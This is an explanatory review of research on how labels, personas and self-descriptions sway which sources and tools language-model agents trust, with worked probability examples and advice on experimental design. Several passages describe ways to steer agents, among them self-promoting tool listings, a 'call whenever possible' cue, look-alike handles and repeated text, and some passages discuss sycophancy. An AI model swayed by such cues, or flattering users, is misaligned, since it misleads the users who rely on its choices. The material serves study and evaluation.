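# How names, personas and self-descriptions change which sources a language model trusts

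## What it means for a model to trust a source

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text how to produce more. Companies now use these models to search the web, choose software tools and pass work to other programs. In these jobs, a model often gets contradictory answers from two sources, and it may have little besides their names and self-descriptions to judge them by.

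Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a language model that can act by calling outside software, whether it will rain in Nairobi tomorrow. The agent has to give one answer, but the two forecast services it queries disagree. PlainCast, whose profile reads "Forecast grid resolution 9 km", forecasts rain. Skyline Weather, whose profile reads "A world-class weather forecast tool", forecasts a dry day. The services are invented, but Wang (2026) wrote both profile phrases for an experiment in *Advertising to Agents* on how models pick tools.

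The *deciding model* is the language model inside the agent, which chooses between sources or decides how far to believe one. A *source* is anything that supplies it with a claim or a service, such as a publisher, person, document, tool or another AI agent. A *cue* is any information about a source other than the content of its claim. Some cues are *labels*, short tags such as a name, a job title, a group or the word "AI". A *self-description*, or profile, is text in which a source describes its own abilities, methods or limits.

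A *track record* is a list of a source's past answers with the correct outcomes, such as PlainCast's last hundred forecasts next to the weather that followed. If Skyline wrote "right 95% of the time" in its own profile, that would still be self-description, because the agent cannot check it. The order in which the two services appear can also sway the agent's choice (order bias), though it gives no information about either service.

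### Where models make such choices

Web search is the familiar setting. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that filter, rank and summarise results on news sites, shopping platforms and search engines, so the agent's selection determines what the user sees.

The problem is sharper in tool directories, because each provider writes its own listing and, as Wang points out, earns traffic whenever an agent picks its tool. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard that connects models to outside tools, a provider can attach hints about a tool's behaviour, such as that it only reads data. The standard requires client software to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a provider can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files. When the hints were first proposed, the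 protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a hint it could not trust.

Agents that work in teams also have to decide which other agents to trust. A2A is a protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another. Each agent publishes an Agent Card that lists its skills, and other agents can search a registry of cards by skill, tag or provider name. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) tells builders that a routing agent reads the skills section when deciding whether to send work at all, so the examples there are "closer to product copy than to documentation".

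### Three places for a persona

A persona is a character that a name or description sets up, such as "a retired nurse from Ohio". Researchers use the word for three different arrangements, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

The persona may belong to the source. *From Single to Societal* (2025) gave a persona to one of two agents, let the pair interact for a single round, and measured the persona's trustworthiness as the rate at which the other agent revised its first answer. However, an instruction to play a character may change what the first agent writes as well as how the second agent receives it.

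A name, persona or self-description may belong to the user, as when a prompt introduces the person asking as a physician. A user who states an opinion is a source like any other, but is also the audience for the reply. This makes possible sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, apply the word only if the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift makes the response less well grounded, less critical or less candid about uncertainty.

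A persona may also belong to the model that decides which source to trust. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, had six models rate the credibility of vague New Age statements on a seven-point scale, attributing each statement either to a physicist or to a spiritual leader. Each model answered once as itself and once in the character of real survey participants. Qwen3.5-27B, answering as itself, rated the statements 4.60 points higher when they were attributed to the spiritual leader. When it answered as the participants, the difference was within 0.05 points. Guan used only two such statements, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the source labels were the same in both runs, and giving the model a persona removed most of their effect.

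### Where credibility comes from

*Credibility and Computing Technology* (Tseng and Fogg, 1999) defines credibility as believability, a perception held by whoever judges the source, and sorts it by where it comes from. Reliability, by contrast, is how often the source is right.

*Presumed* credibility rests on general assumptions about a type of source, such as that friends tell the truth and car salespeople may not. *Reputed* credibility rests on what third parties report, including prizes and official titles. *Surface* credibility comes from simple inspection, for instance of a web page's design. *Experienced* credibility comes from first-hand dealings over time. The later book *Persuasive Technology* renames it *earned* credibility and gives the example of a site that has supplied accurate information over the past year.

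A label alone can affect how much people trust a source. Tseng and Fogg cite an experiment in which researchers labelled one piece of technology a "specialist" and another a "generalist". People found the specialist more credible, although only the label differed.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) applies two of these categories to language models. It tests presumed credibility by comparing kinds of source, such as governments and social media users, and reputed credibility by varying signs of popularity, such as a newspaper's circulation.

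Earned credibility carries over less neatly to models, because a person remembers having been misled, while a model usually begins a conversation with no memory of earlier ones. The prompt therefore has to supply the model's "experience" of a source as text. Models can use such text. In another of Guan's studies, the prompt contained a twenty-week log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, one of whom was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. Each of the six models chose to consult the better forecaster in at least 96% of trials.

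Self-descriptions fit the scheme awkwardly. They often imitate reputed or earned credibility ("trusted by thousands", "years of accurate forecasts"), but only the source itself vouches for them, and it gains from being believed.

### What the agent should believe about the rain

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should decide which of two or more rival experts is most credible. The Nairobi agent is in the same position, and if it knows how reliable the two services are, its problem has an exact answer.

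Suppose PlainCast is right 80% of the time and Skyline 60%, each equally often on wet and dry days. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Before the agent hears from either, rain and no rain are equally probable. The services can disagree in two ways:

- PlainCast is right and Skyline is wrong: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
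- PlainCast is wrong and Skyline is right: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

They agree on all other days, so the calculation excludes those days. When they disagree, the probability that PlainCast is right is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%. This is lower than 80% because Skyline's contrary forecast is some evidence against PlainCast's.

The assumptions are easier to change if we do the same calculation in odds. PlainCast's odds of being right are 4 to 1 and Skyline's are 1.5 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives about 2.67 to 1 in favour of rain, which the agent multiplies by its prior odds. In a dry season, when the prior probability of rain is only 20%, the prior odds are 0.25 to 1 and the result is about 0.67 to 1, or a 40% chance of rain. The agent should then expect a dry day, as the *less* reliable service predicts. So a model that goes against the better source has not necessarily misjudged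 the sources, because it may have had prior information about the question.

Independence matters too. If both services buy data from the same supplier, they will tend to be wrong on the same days. Suppose they are both right on 55% of days, rather than the 48% expected if they were independent. PlainCast alone is then right on 25% of days and Skyline alone on 5%, so when only one is right, the chance that it is PlainCast rises from 73% to 83%.

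This calculation has no separate term for a name or a profile, so a label should matter only by changing the estimates of 80% and 60%. If services that call themselves "world-class" did forecast better, the agent might raise Skyline from 60% to 70%, and the probability of rain would fall from 73% to 63%. The phrase would have to raise Skyline's estimate by twenty percentage points to make the two services equally credible. A hedge such as "I may be wrong" should likewise lower the estimate if the source hedges more often when it is wrong.

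### Rating, believing and choosing

When researchers say a model "trusts" a source, they mean a pattern in the model's outputs, and they measure at least three such patterns. The model can rate the source as reliable when asked. It can move its belief towards the source's claim, and the size of that move is the *belief shift*. Or it can choose the source over another, and the percentage of trials in which it does so is the source's *pick share*.

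In the Nairobi case, the three measures have different correct values. The ratings should be 80% and 60%, and belief in rain should rise from 50% to 73%, a shift of 23 points. But if both kinds of wrong answer are equally bad, the agent should always side with PlainCast, which gives a pick share of 100%. An agent that sided with PlainCast in only 73% of disagreements, to match its belief, would be right in about 60% of them instead of 73%. A lopsided pick share is therefore weak evidence of strong trust, because a small difference in estimated reliability can justify it.

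The three also differ in practice. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 open-weight models, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families, which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with the answers the models favoured when such sources contradicted each other. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated and actual preferences were opposite, and both were statistically significant. Khan and colleagues found a similar reversal in GPT-4.1-Mini, which seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers when asked directly and those with more followers when it chose between stories.

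Ratings and belief shifts can also diverge. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5, numerical questions. They then told each model that a named news outlet had given a different figure and asked again. They define *source discernment* as the correlation between the size of the belief shift and the outlet's reliability, as measured by a composite of published ratings. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.06, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one.

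A perfect score was impossible, because the size of a shift also depends on how far the new figure is from the old one. Comparing outlets on the same question with the same degree of error removes this problem, but the models still moved further for the more reliable outlet only 51 to 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. When prompted to rate the outlet first, the models gave ratings that correlated 0.41 with the published ones, and their belief shifts correlated 0.46 with their own ratings. So the models judged the outlets only moderately well and only partly used those judgements.

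A model may judge a partner correctly and still act poorly when each action has a cost. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven recent models 324 scenarios in which relying on a partner, checking its work or replacing it each had a stated cost. In one scenario, the cheapest course was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and to tie pay to performance after it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 instead tied pay to performance after the success and bought a full guarantee after the failure. They correctly chose more protection after the failure, but overpaid both times. In a subset of 24 scenarios, giving the models the exact probabilities fixed some errors and introduced others. Not all current models have this weakness, since GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

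### When following a cue is a mistake

By this calculation, a cue effect is reasonable if the cue gives the deciding model new information about how often the source is right on questions of this kind, and if the effect is roughly as large as that information supports. The name "national weather service" may be a fair reason to raise an estimate of a source's accuracy when the model has no other evidence, but it should add almost nothing once the model has seen a thousand of the source's recorded forecasts.

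A model can trust a source too much or too little. In Tseng and Fogg's terms, someone who believes a source that is not credible makes a gullibility error, and someone who rejects a source that would have been useful makes an incredulity error. Making a model suspicious of everything reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer is correct, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a bare assertion is sometimes true. An agent that follows Skyline because of the words "world-class" has therefore made a mistake even if tomorrow stays dry.

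It is harder to judge how much a model should discount hearsay. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models for the probability of a statement before and after giving them one new piece of information, introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang tested 15 model configurations, from Qwen3-8B to GPT-6.1 Sol. In 13 of them, the probability moved less in the expected direction with "Someone said that", by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. Some discount for hearsay seems right, but this experiment can't show whether two points is too little or nine too much. Its data record only the direction in which each piece of information should move the probability, so Jhang makes no claim about the proper amount.

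An experimenter can judge more firmly whether a model's trust is warranted by fixing the sources' reliabilities in advance. Shapira and colleagues told models that a source had been correct on a given percentage of previous questions, and Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) all followed the source more often as the percentage rose. Alternatively, an experimenter can vary a cue that carries no information, which should have no effect. Most cues that models meet in use, such as a job title or a newspaper's name, fall between these two cases, and researchers can often defend the direction of their effect but not say how large it should be.

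## Building a test in which only the description changes

To test whether the words "world-class" make the Nairobi agent more likely to pick Skyline, we need pairs of sources that differ only in those words, and a procedure that balances all other differences between the sources with and without them. Counting how often the agent picks each service isn't enough, because the services also differ in name, forecast and place in the list.

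### Writing the pair

Both sources need equally good content. Schuster and colleagues started from fictional people, buildings and products, so no model could have learned the right answer in training. They then changed one attribute of each, such as a date or a budget, to an equally plausible value. They put both versions in plain tables so that writing style could not sway the choice, and attributed them to invented newspapers, agencies and people.

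Invented sources can show how a model treats a type of source, but not how it treats a particular outlet such as the BBC. Khan and colleagues instead put real outlets' names on stories with the same meaning. This captures the reputation a model has learned for each outlet, but doesn't show which part of that reputation (accuracy, politics, fame) affected the result.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, came even closer to real use by letting 12 agents search the web for products, hotels and papers. The researchers compared results from different sites that met the same requirements of the request. Because such results still differ in ways nobody checked, they ran a further experiment in which they swapped the site labels between two results and left the text unchanged. They showed each version in both orders, for four runs per pair.

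Swapping the labels is worth copying even with invented sources, because the experimenter has only judged them to be equally good. If they still differ in quality, the difference helps the label in one version of the test and hurts it in the other.

### Changing one cue

Adding a phrase to a profile also makes it longer. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked models to recommend one of two matched products and found that GPT-4o almost always chose the one whose listing had an extra sentence, even when the sentence was neutral. So anyone who compares a "world-class" profile with a shorter plain one is measuring the effect of length as well as wording. Wang padded the plainer listing with filler such as "This entry is displayed in the category view" until the lengths matched.

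A phrase can also change how the model fills in facts the prompt leaves out. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o-mini play a grocery shopper and varied the price of a product. When the price was higher, the model also filled in a higher price for the shopper's last purchase and for the competing product. Adding "Dr" before a name could similarly change the age or employer the model fills in.

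Stating the missing facts leaves the model less to assume. When Song and colleagues gave two products the same price, all five models they tested picked the one from the preferred site less often, by 3 to 28 points. But Gui and Toubia warn that the details a prompt spells out become artificially prominent in the model's decision. A full profile therefore fills the gaps left by a single cue but gives the model more to weigh.

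A full profile also looks more like a real listing, but its effect can't be attributed to any one line. Buecheler and colleagues used an intermediate design with three cues, each either present or replaced by neutral filler, which gives eight combinations. They found no sign that the cues strengthened or weakened one another, but with six product pairs they could have missed a moderate interaction.

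### Running both orders

Suppose a test uses 100 matched pairs, with a label on one source in each pair, and runs each pair in both orders. The model picks the labelled source 78 times when it comes first and 42 times when it comes second. That is 120 out of 200 trials, or 60%, which is 10 points above chance. The model picks whichever source comes first in 78 trials when that source is labelled and 58 when it isn't, or 68% overall.

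A test that always listed the labelled source first would have given a result of 78% and nearly tripled the label's apparent effect. Always listing it second would have given 42%, making it appear that the label made the model less likely to choose that source.

Averaging the two orders does not remove all the influence of order. If the model picks the first source both times, the pair adds one pick to each source regardless of the label, which pulls the pick share towards 50%. Suppose that happened in 36 of the 100 pairs. In the other 64, the model picked the same source in both orders, choosing the labelled one in 42 pairs and the plain one in 22. The model therefore favoured the labelled source in 66% of the pairs that order did not decide.

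The same totals fit a very different model that never chose the plain source both times in a pair. It chose the labelled source both times in 20 pairs, whichever source was in the first slot in 58, and whichever was in the second slot in 22. Telling these two models apart requires keeping the results for each pair.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, sorted pairs this way. The data came from an earlier experiment in which models chose between a human's and a model's description of the same item. Across 27 runs, the share of picks that went to the first description ranged from 11% to 92%, and order decided the choice for a median of 40% of the items. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, order decided the choice for 72% of the items, which cut the share of picks that went to the model-written text from 83% to 63%.

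Wang measured order bias by giving agents two identical tool listings. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, each picked the first listing in roughly 86% of trials. In an exploratory experiment with two neutral listings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second in 79% of trials. This bias partly hid its response to sales language. It picked the sales-heavy listing 18 points more often than chance overall, but 39 points more often in the two applications where it chose both slots about equally.

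A model's order bias changes with the material, so researchers can't measure it once and subtract it. GPT-5.4-nano's 72-point gap shrank to 47 points when the listings were equivalent rather than identical, and disappeared when only one of the tools covered the region the task needed. GPT-5.4-mini's gap fell from 72 to 35 points in applications that Wang had held back for a final check. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise finds position bias mostly where two options are close in value. This is a problem for tests of cues, because they depend on closely matched sources.

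Some models show little order bias, at least on some tasks. In *PerSo* (2026), where models chose between two persuaders, 12 of 15 models took the first option 45% to 58% of the time, and the other three favoured the second. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports low position bias for most models in a list of 48 items, and a stronger bias in humans. Nobody can tell in advance whether order will matter, so running both orders is a worthwhile precaution, even though it doubles the number of trials. Longer lists need more runs. Song and colleagues tested every rotation, so a list of ten results took ten runs.

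### Leaving the cue out, and checking that it registered

The no-cue condition shows what the model would have done anyway. Schuster and colleagues first asked each question without sources, then measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they added sources. This cancels out any bias the model already had towards a particular answer. In the no-cue condition, leaving the source blank is safer than writing a line such as "No source available", which a model may treat as a reason to doubt the claim.

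A test of whether a model changes its mind must ask the question twice in the no-cue condition too. Guan measured models' confidence in a belief before and after an expert commented on it. As a control, Guan asked three of the models twice with no expert comment in between. Their average confidence moved by no more than 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, so repeating the question could not explain the much larger drops that followed some of the experts' comments.

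When a label has no effect, the model may have treated it as irrelevant or may not have registered it. Guan checked this in the river-forecast study by asking the models how many of the 20 weeks the better forecaster had got right. The correct answer was 18, and the models' average answers ranged from 14.25 for GPT-5 to 18 for three others.

Wang tested whether an obvious cue would change which tool the models picked. A sentence saying that agents should call the tool "whenever possible" raised its selection rate by 49 percentage points in GPT-5.4-nano and 38 in GPT-5.4-mini. If even that cue had failed, a null result for a milder phrase would have been weak evidence that the phrase had no effect.

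A recall question draws attention to the label, so it belongs in a separate conversation from the choice. However, recall in one conversation doesn't prove that the label registered in the other.

### Choosing a measure

A forced choice between two sources comes closest to what an agent does in use. But as in the Nairobi case, even a slight preference can lead a model to pick the same source 100% of the time. Schuster and colleagues partly avoided this problem by recording the probability the model gave to each answer instead of the answer itself. This works only where the experimenter can see those probabilities. To check whether forcing a choice had created the preferences, they also added the option "Can't be answered". Most models still chose one of the two answers most of the time, and 11 of the 13 ranked the types of source in the same order as before.

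An advantage of measuring belief shifts is that we can sometimes compare them with a correct value, such as the rise from 50% to 73% in the Nairobi case. But this requires a first answer as a baseline, and how far the belief can move depends on that answer.

Asking the model directly which source is more credible is the easiest method, but it least resembles how models are used. Besides the reversals described earlier, Schuster and colleagues found that the models' stated preference was significantly stronger than the preference shown in their behavior in 139 of 195 comparisons.

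### Ceilings and floors

Buecheler and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between headphones. When the two products cost the same, the model chose the one with the cue in at least 95% of trials for each of six cues. Pick share was too close to its ceiling to separate these cues. The researchers then raised the price of the product with the cue until the model chose it only half the time. The weakest of the six cues offset a price difference of 1.6%, and the strongest offset 21.4%.

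Ranking cues by pick share even put some in the wrong order. "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of trials at equal prices, whereas "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" won 72% against a listing that gave the same fact as a return rate. Yet the stock cue offset a price difference of only 1.6%, and the buyer cue offset one of 22.3%. For sources of information, we could use stated accuracy instead of price, lowering it for the labelled source until the model no longer preferred that source.

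A floor effect can also make a cue look selective when it isn't. A label that doubles the odds of a claim raises its probability from 50% to 67%, but from 2% to only 4%. In percentage points, the label seems to affect one kind of claim much more than the other.

Guan ran into this problem with claims that spirits had caused events in the fictional village. The models rated these claims between 0 and 7 out of 100 when no one endorsed them, and the ratings differed by at most 6 points depending on whether the better or the worse forecaster endorsed them. Guan then cast the models as villagers in a world where spirits exist, which raised the starting ratings to between 26 and 63. In Qwen3.5-27B, the difference between the two endorsements grew from 2 points to 18, so the low starting ratings had probably hidden it. In the other five models, it stayed below 10 points even with the higher starting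 ratings. The new prompt also gave the models a persona, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the higher starting ratings.

### Fixing the analysis and counting prompts

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that researchers can quickly try many prompts, settings and rules for reading a language model's answers. Some combination will show an effect by luck. To guard against this, Wang fixed the hypotheses, listings and analysis before the main runs, and kept 3 of 14 applications for a single final test. In that test, the combined effect of several kinds of praise held up, but no single kind reached significance. This is only weak evidence that the individual kinds have no effect, because the small held-out set could reliably detect only effects of 16 to 26 points.

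The plan should also fix the model version and hosting service. Guan threw out an early Qwen run that mixed several hosting services, because it behaved differently.

The most important decision in the plan is what to count as one observation. When Guan's models rated the New Age statements as themselves, the study used only four prompts (two statements, each with two possible sources), repeated across 301 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B gave the same rating to a given prompt every time, so for these two models the repeats added no information beyond one run of each prompt.

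If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, *m* runs are equivalent to *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent observations. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 for direct answers from Qwen3-8B. At that correlation, two runs are equivalent to 1.02 independent observations, and 300 runs are equivalent to 1.03.

Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, may do little to vary its ratings. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that three small open-weight models gave practically the same ratings whenever they saw the same prompt, and that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 made no significant difference.

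Some prompts may be worth repeating. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that with only one output per prompt, random variation can be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. A few repeats in a pilot will show how much a model's answers vary, and the rest of the budget can then go to new pairs.

Żatuchin's re-analysis of whether models prefer text they wrote themselves shows how far the wrong unit of analysis can mislead. Treating each trial as the unit gave a highly significant preference (*z* = 3.9), but treating each combination of writer and chooser as the unit gave no clear evidence of a preference (*p* = 0.14).

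Żatuchin also calculated how often a study would detect a true preference of 5 points. With five models and 200 trials per combination, it would do so 66% of the time. Increasing the number of trials per combination to 3,000 raises the detection rate to 85% and takes 75,000 trials in total. Using eight models with 200 trials per combination raises it to 86% and takes 12,800.

Adding pairs to a test of cues, on more topics and in more wordings, serves the same purpose as adding models to a test of models. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials on only six product pairs in each of two categories, and their estimate for one cue ranged from 10% to over 26% depending on the pair.

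### Which way each fault pushes the result

If a flaw in a test shrinks the measured effect, there is more reason to trust a positive result and less reason to trust a null one. Schuster and colleagues found that models with more order bias showed smaller source preferences, so the true preferences may well be larger than the measured ones. Other flaws inflate the effect or reverse its direction.

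| Fault | What it does to the measured effect of the cue |
|---|---|
| The labelled source always comes first | Inflates it if the model favours the first slot; shrinks or reverses it if the model favours the second |
| Both orders run, but order decides many pairs | Shrinks it towards zero |
| The labelled profile is longer | Probably inflates it, judging by GPT-4o's response to a neutral sentence |
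| The model infers unstated facts from the cue | Pushes it either way, depending on the inference |
| The cue does not register | Shrinks it towards zero |
| Pick shares lie near 0% or 100% | Hides differences between cues |
| Some claims start near the end of the scale | Creates a false difference between kinds of claim |
| The model states a preference instead of choosing | Usually inflates it, sometimes reverses it |
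| The experimenter picks prompts or analyses after seeing results | Inflates it |
| Repeats count as independent observations | Leaves its size alone but makes it look too certain |

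## Testing publisher names and kinds of source

A name like "Kenya Meteorological Department" gives the deciding model both the kind of source (a government agency) and the particular agency. An invented name gives only the kind, so it is simpler to start with invented names.

### Governments, newspapers and individuals

Schuster and colleagues invented government agencies (the "Civil Registry" of a fictional town), newspapers (the town's "Herald"), private people, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505. They credited two contradictory tables to different kinds of source and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. The 13 models, released in 2024 and 2025, produced largely the same ranking, with governments first, newspapers second, and private people and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both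 kinds of individual.

Favoring government sources seems a sensible default for the facts in the test, such as a person's date of birth or marital status, which a registry records and a stranger may not know. However, the researchers matched each agency to its subject, so facts about people came from a civil registry, while the newspapers had general names. Part of the preference for government sources may therefore come from their apparent expertise. One way to test this would be to attribute a product's price to the civil registry.

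All 13 models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Every model preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available", though some of that preference may be a reaction to the phrase itself.

### Repeating a claim

The ranking was fragile. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users and strengthened the users' side in three ways.

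| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference | New evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points | Yes, if the users are independent |
| Two users, both named above one table | 6.2 points | Yes, if the users are independent |
| One user, with the table printed twice | 30.0 points | No |

When the table appeared twice, all the models switched to the social media claim, even if both copies came from the same user. When the table appeared once with two names above it, they stayed with the government's claim.

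A second user who disagrees with the agency should lower a model's confidence in the agency. Suppose the agency is right 80% of the time and each user 60%, with independent errors. If one user disagrees with the agency, it has a 73% chance of being right, as in the Nairobi case. If two users disagree with it, its chance falls to 64% (odds of 4 / (1.5 × 1.5), or about 1.78 to 1). If those two users were each right 70% of the time, the agency's chance would be 42%, and a model should side with the users. But the first two arrangements in the table contain the same evidence, and one moved the models more than five times as far as the other, so most of the effect must come from the repeated text.

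Gemma-3-4B, one of the smaller models, initially preferred the government source to social media by only 3.4 points, and repetition moved the preference by 33.2 points. Most models even preferred a repeated table with no source to a sourced table shown once. Instructing the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking.

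This matters for any agent that searches the web, where many sites may copy one press release. Experimenters also need to state each source's claim equally often in the prompt; otherwise the test measures repetition as well as trust.

### Real publishers

Khan and colleagues tested 12 models on real news outlets, academic journals and conferences, and online shops. The newest models were GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, from April 2025. In the controlled tests, only the source differed between the two options. A model chose between two news stories or two papers with the same meaning, or between two listings of an identical product at the same price.

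Khan and colleagues calculated the percentage of comparisons that each source won. If a model always followed one strict ranking of the sources, these percentages would spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. When they asked GPT-4.1-Mini directly which political news outlets had higher standards, the standard deviation was 29.0, so the model was following a nearly strict ranking. When it chose between stories, the standard deviation fell to 18.1, so the outlet's name still mattered, but much less consistently.

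Preferences among shops varied more between models. The standard deviation was 18.3 points for GPT-4.1-Mini and zero for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Zero means every shop won exactly half its comparisons, which happens when a model always picks the same slot and the test runs both orders. These two small models may have been unable to express any preference in this test.

Some of the preferences look like sensible judgements of expertise. When models chose seminar reading, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons for papers about health and 19% for papers about computer vision. Best Buy, an electronics retailer, won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. Other preferences are harder to defend, such as ranking *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist translation workshop for papers in computational linguistics. Models also treated an outlet's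 age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since.

The form of the name matters too. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Models' preferences usually carried over to similar-looking versions of a name. Khan and colleagues point out that this helps impostors, who can choose a web address or handle that resembles a trusted one.

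### When the name outweighs the content

Khan and colleagues tested whether outlets' names still affect a model's choice when the articles themselves differ. They used coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same story. Each model picked one of three articles, first with the outlets' names hidden and then with them shown. In further runs, the researchers swapped the names between articles.

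Showing the outlets' names substantially changed the choices of the larger models, which mostly favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Their choices followed the names when these were swapped, so they chose articles from right-leaning outlets more often under left-leaning or centrist names. Smaller models from the same companies mostly chose the different outlets at similar rates. Telling models to ignore preconceptions about outlets made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

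In this setting, the outlet's name often affected the models' choice more than the article's text did. Nobody scored the articles for accuracy, so we don't know whether the models chose worse ones. They had to pick the article that best met "journalistic standards", and an outlet's reputation is relevant to that. The experiment shows that a model's choice of articles can reflect how it rates the outlets more than how it responds to the politics in the text. An audit that counts left-leaning picks while the outlets' names are visible will confuse the two.

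Song and colleagues offer a stronger test of whether a name can lead an agent to choose a worse option, because they could count how many of the user's requirements each search result met. They tested 12 agents, including several 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and academic papers.

Every agent favoured some sites and avoided others in all three areas, even among results that met the same requirements. All 12 favoured Walmart, by 11 to 25 percentage points over an average site, but only two favoured Target, which is also a general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

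The researchers then compared pairs of results in which one met exactly one requirement fewer than the other. Suppose a user wants a hotel with parking and a pool, and one of two hotels has no pool. Looking only at cases in which the agent selected one result and not the other, the median rates at which it selected the worse one were:

- 68% when the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site
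- 19% when both came from neutral sites
- 2% when the worse result came from an avoided site and the better one from a favoured site

These rates don't prove that the names caused the bad choices. Song and colleagues used the same runs to decide which sites an agent favoured, so another attractive feature of a site's results, such as a clearer description, could have influenced both the classification and the choice. Counting requirements also gives them all equal weight, so a missing pool counts the same as a missing parking space.

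Their label-swapping experiment rules out these explanations because it kept the text the same. In shopping, displaying a favoured site instead of an avoided one raised an item's selection rate by 19 points in GPT-5.4-nano and 65 points in Llama 4 Maverick, with the other models in between. The effect was 9 to 21 points for papers and 3 to 24 points for accommodation, where it was not statistically significant for three models. The site's identity therefore affects selection by itself, though less for hotels than the 68% figure might suggest.

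In another experiment, the agents saw the same search results with and without their sources. Restoring the sources raised the scores of favoured sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of the eleven models in this comparison, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change, so deleting a publisher's name from the text but leaving its address removes little of the cue.

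### How a model could learn to favour a site

Khan and colleagues checked whether models favour outlets that their training text often associates with quality. They searched ten large collections of training text for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low with the models, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. How often a name and the phrase appear together therefore can't explain the ranking, although these counts ignore what the documents say about each outlet.

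Song and colleagues tested another explanation by creating a preference from scratch. They trained three small models on pairs of products, rewarding them for choosing the product that better met the request. Each product carried the name of one of two made-up shops, such as Kelto and Varnis. When the better product came from Kelto in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose Kelto in 70% to 75% of pairs where both products were equally good. When the better product came from Kelto in 20% of the training pairs, they chose Kelto in 24% to 29% of the equally good pairs. When the better products were split evenly between the two shops, the models had no preference.

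The models learned to favour the name even though the reward depended only on how well the product met the request. They could come to favour real sites in the same way. Song and colleagues found that sites whose results met users' requirements well tended to receive higher preference scores. Relying on the name is useful when the agent can't inspect the product, but it is a mistake when the agent can see that the other product is better.

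### Whether belief follows reliability

An agent may be right to prefer one newspaper to another if the first is more accurate. To test this, Ashkinaze and colleagues selected 132 news sites so that popularity and reliability varied separately, with 22 sites for each combination of three popularity levels and two reliability levels.

In their experiment, described earlier, each model gave a number, received a site's figure and answered again. One question was what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. The site's figure was always the true answer multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3.

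Source discernment, the correlation between the resulting belief shifts and the sites' reliability, is a rank correlation: it compares two orderings and ignores the distances between the values. Suppose four sites, from most to least reliable, produce shifts of 12, 3, 9 and 5 points. The shifts then rank 1, 4, 2 and 3, while reliability ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4. With *d* as the difference between a site's two ranks and *n* as the number of sites, the correlation is

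1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) / (4 × 15) = 0.4

The 13 models fell far short of this. Overall, belief shift had a correlation of 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, so the models gave very little weight to either, but about twice as much to popularity. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the models learned to use popularity as a proxy for trustworthiness.

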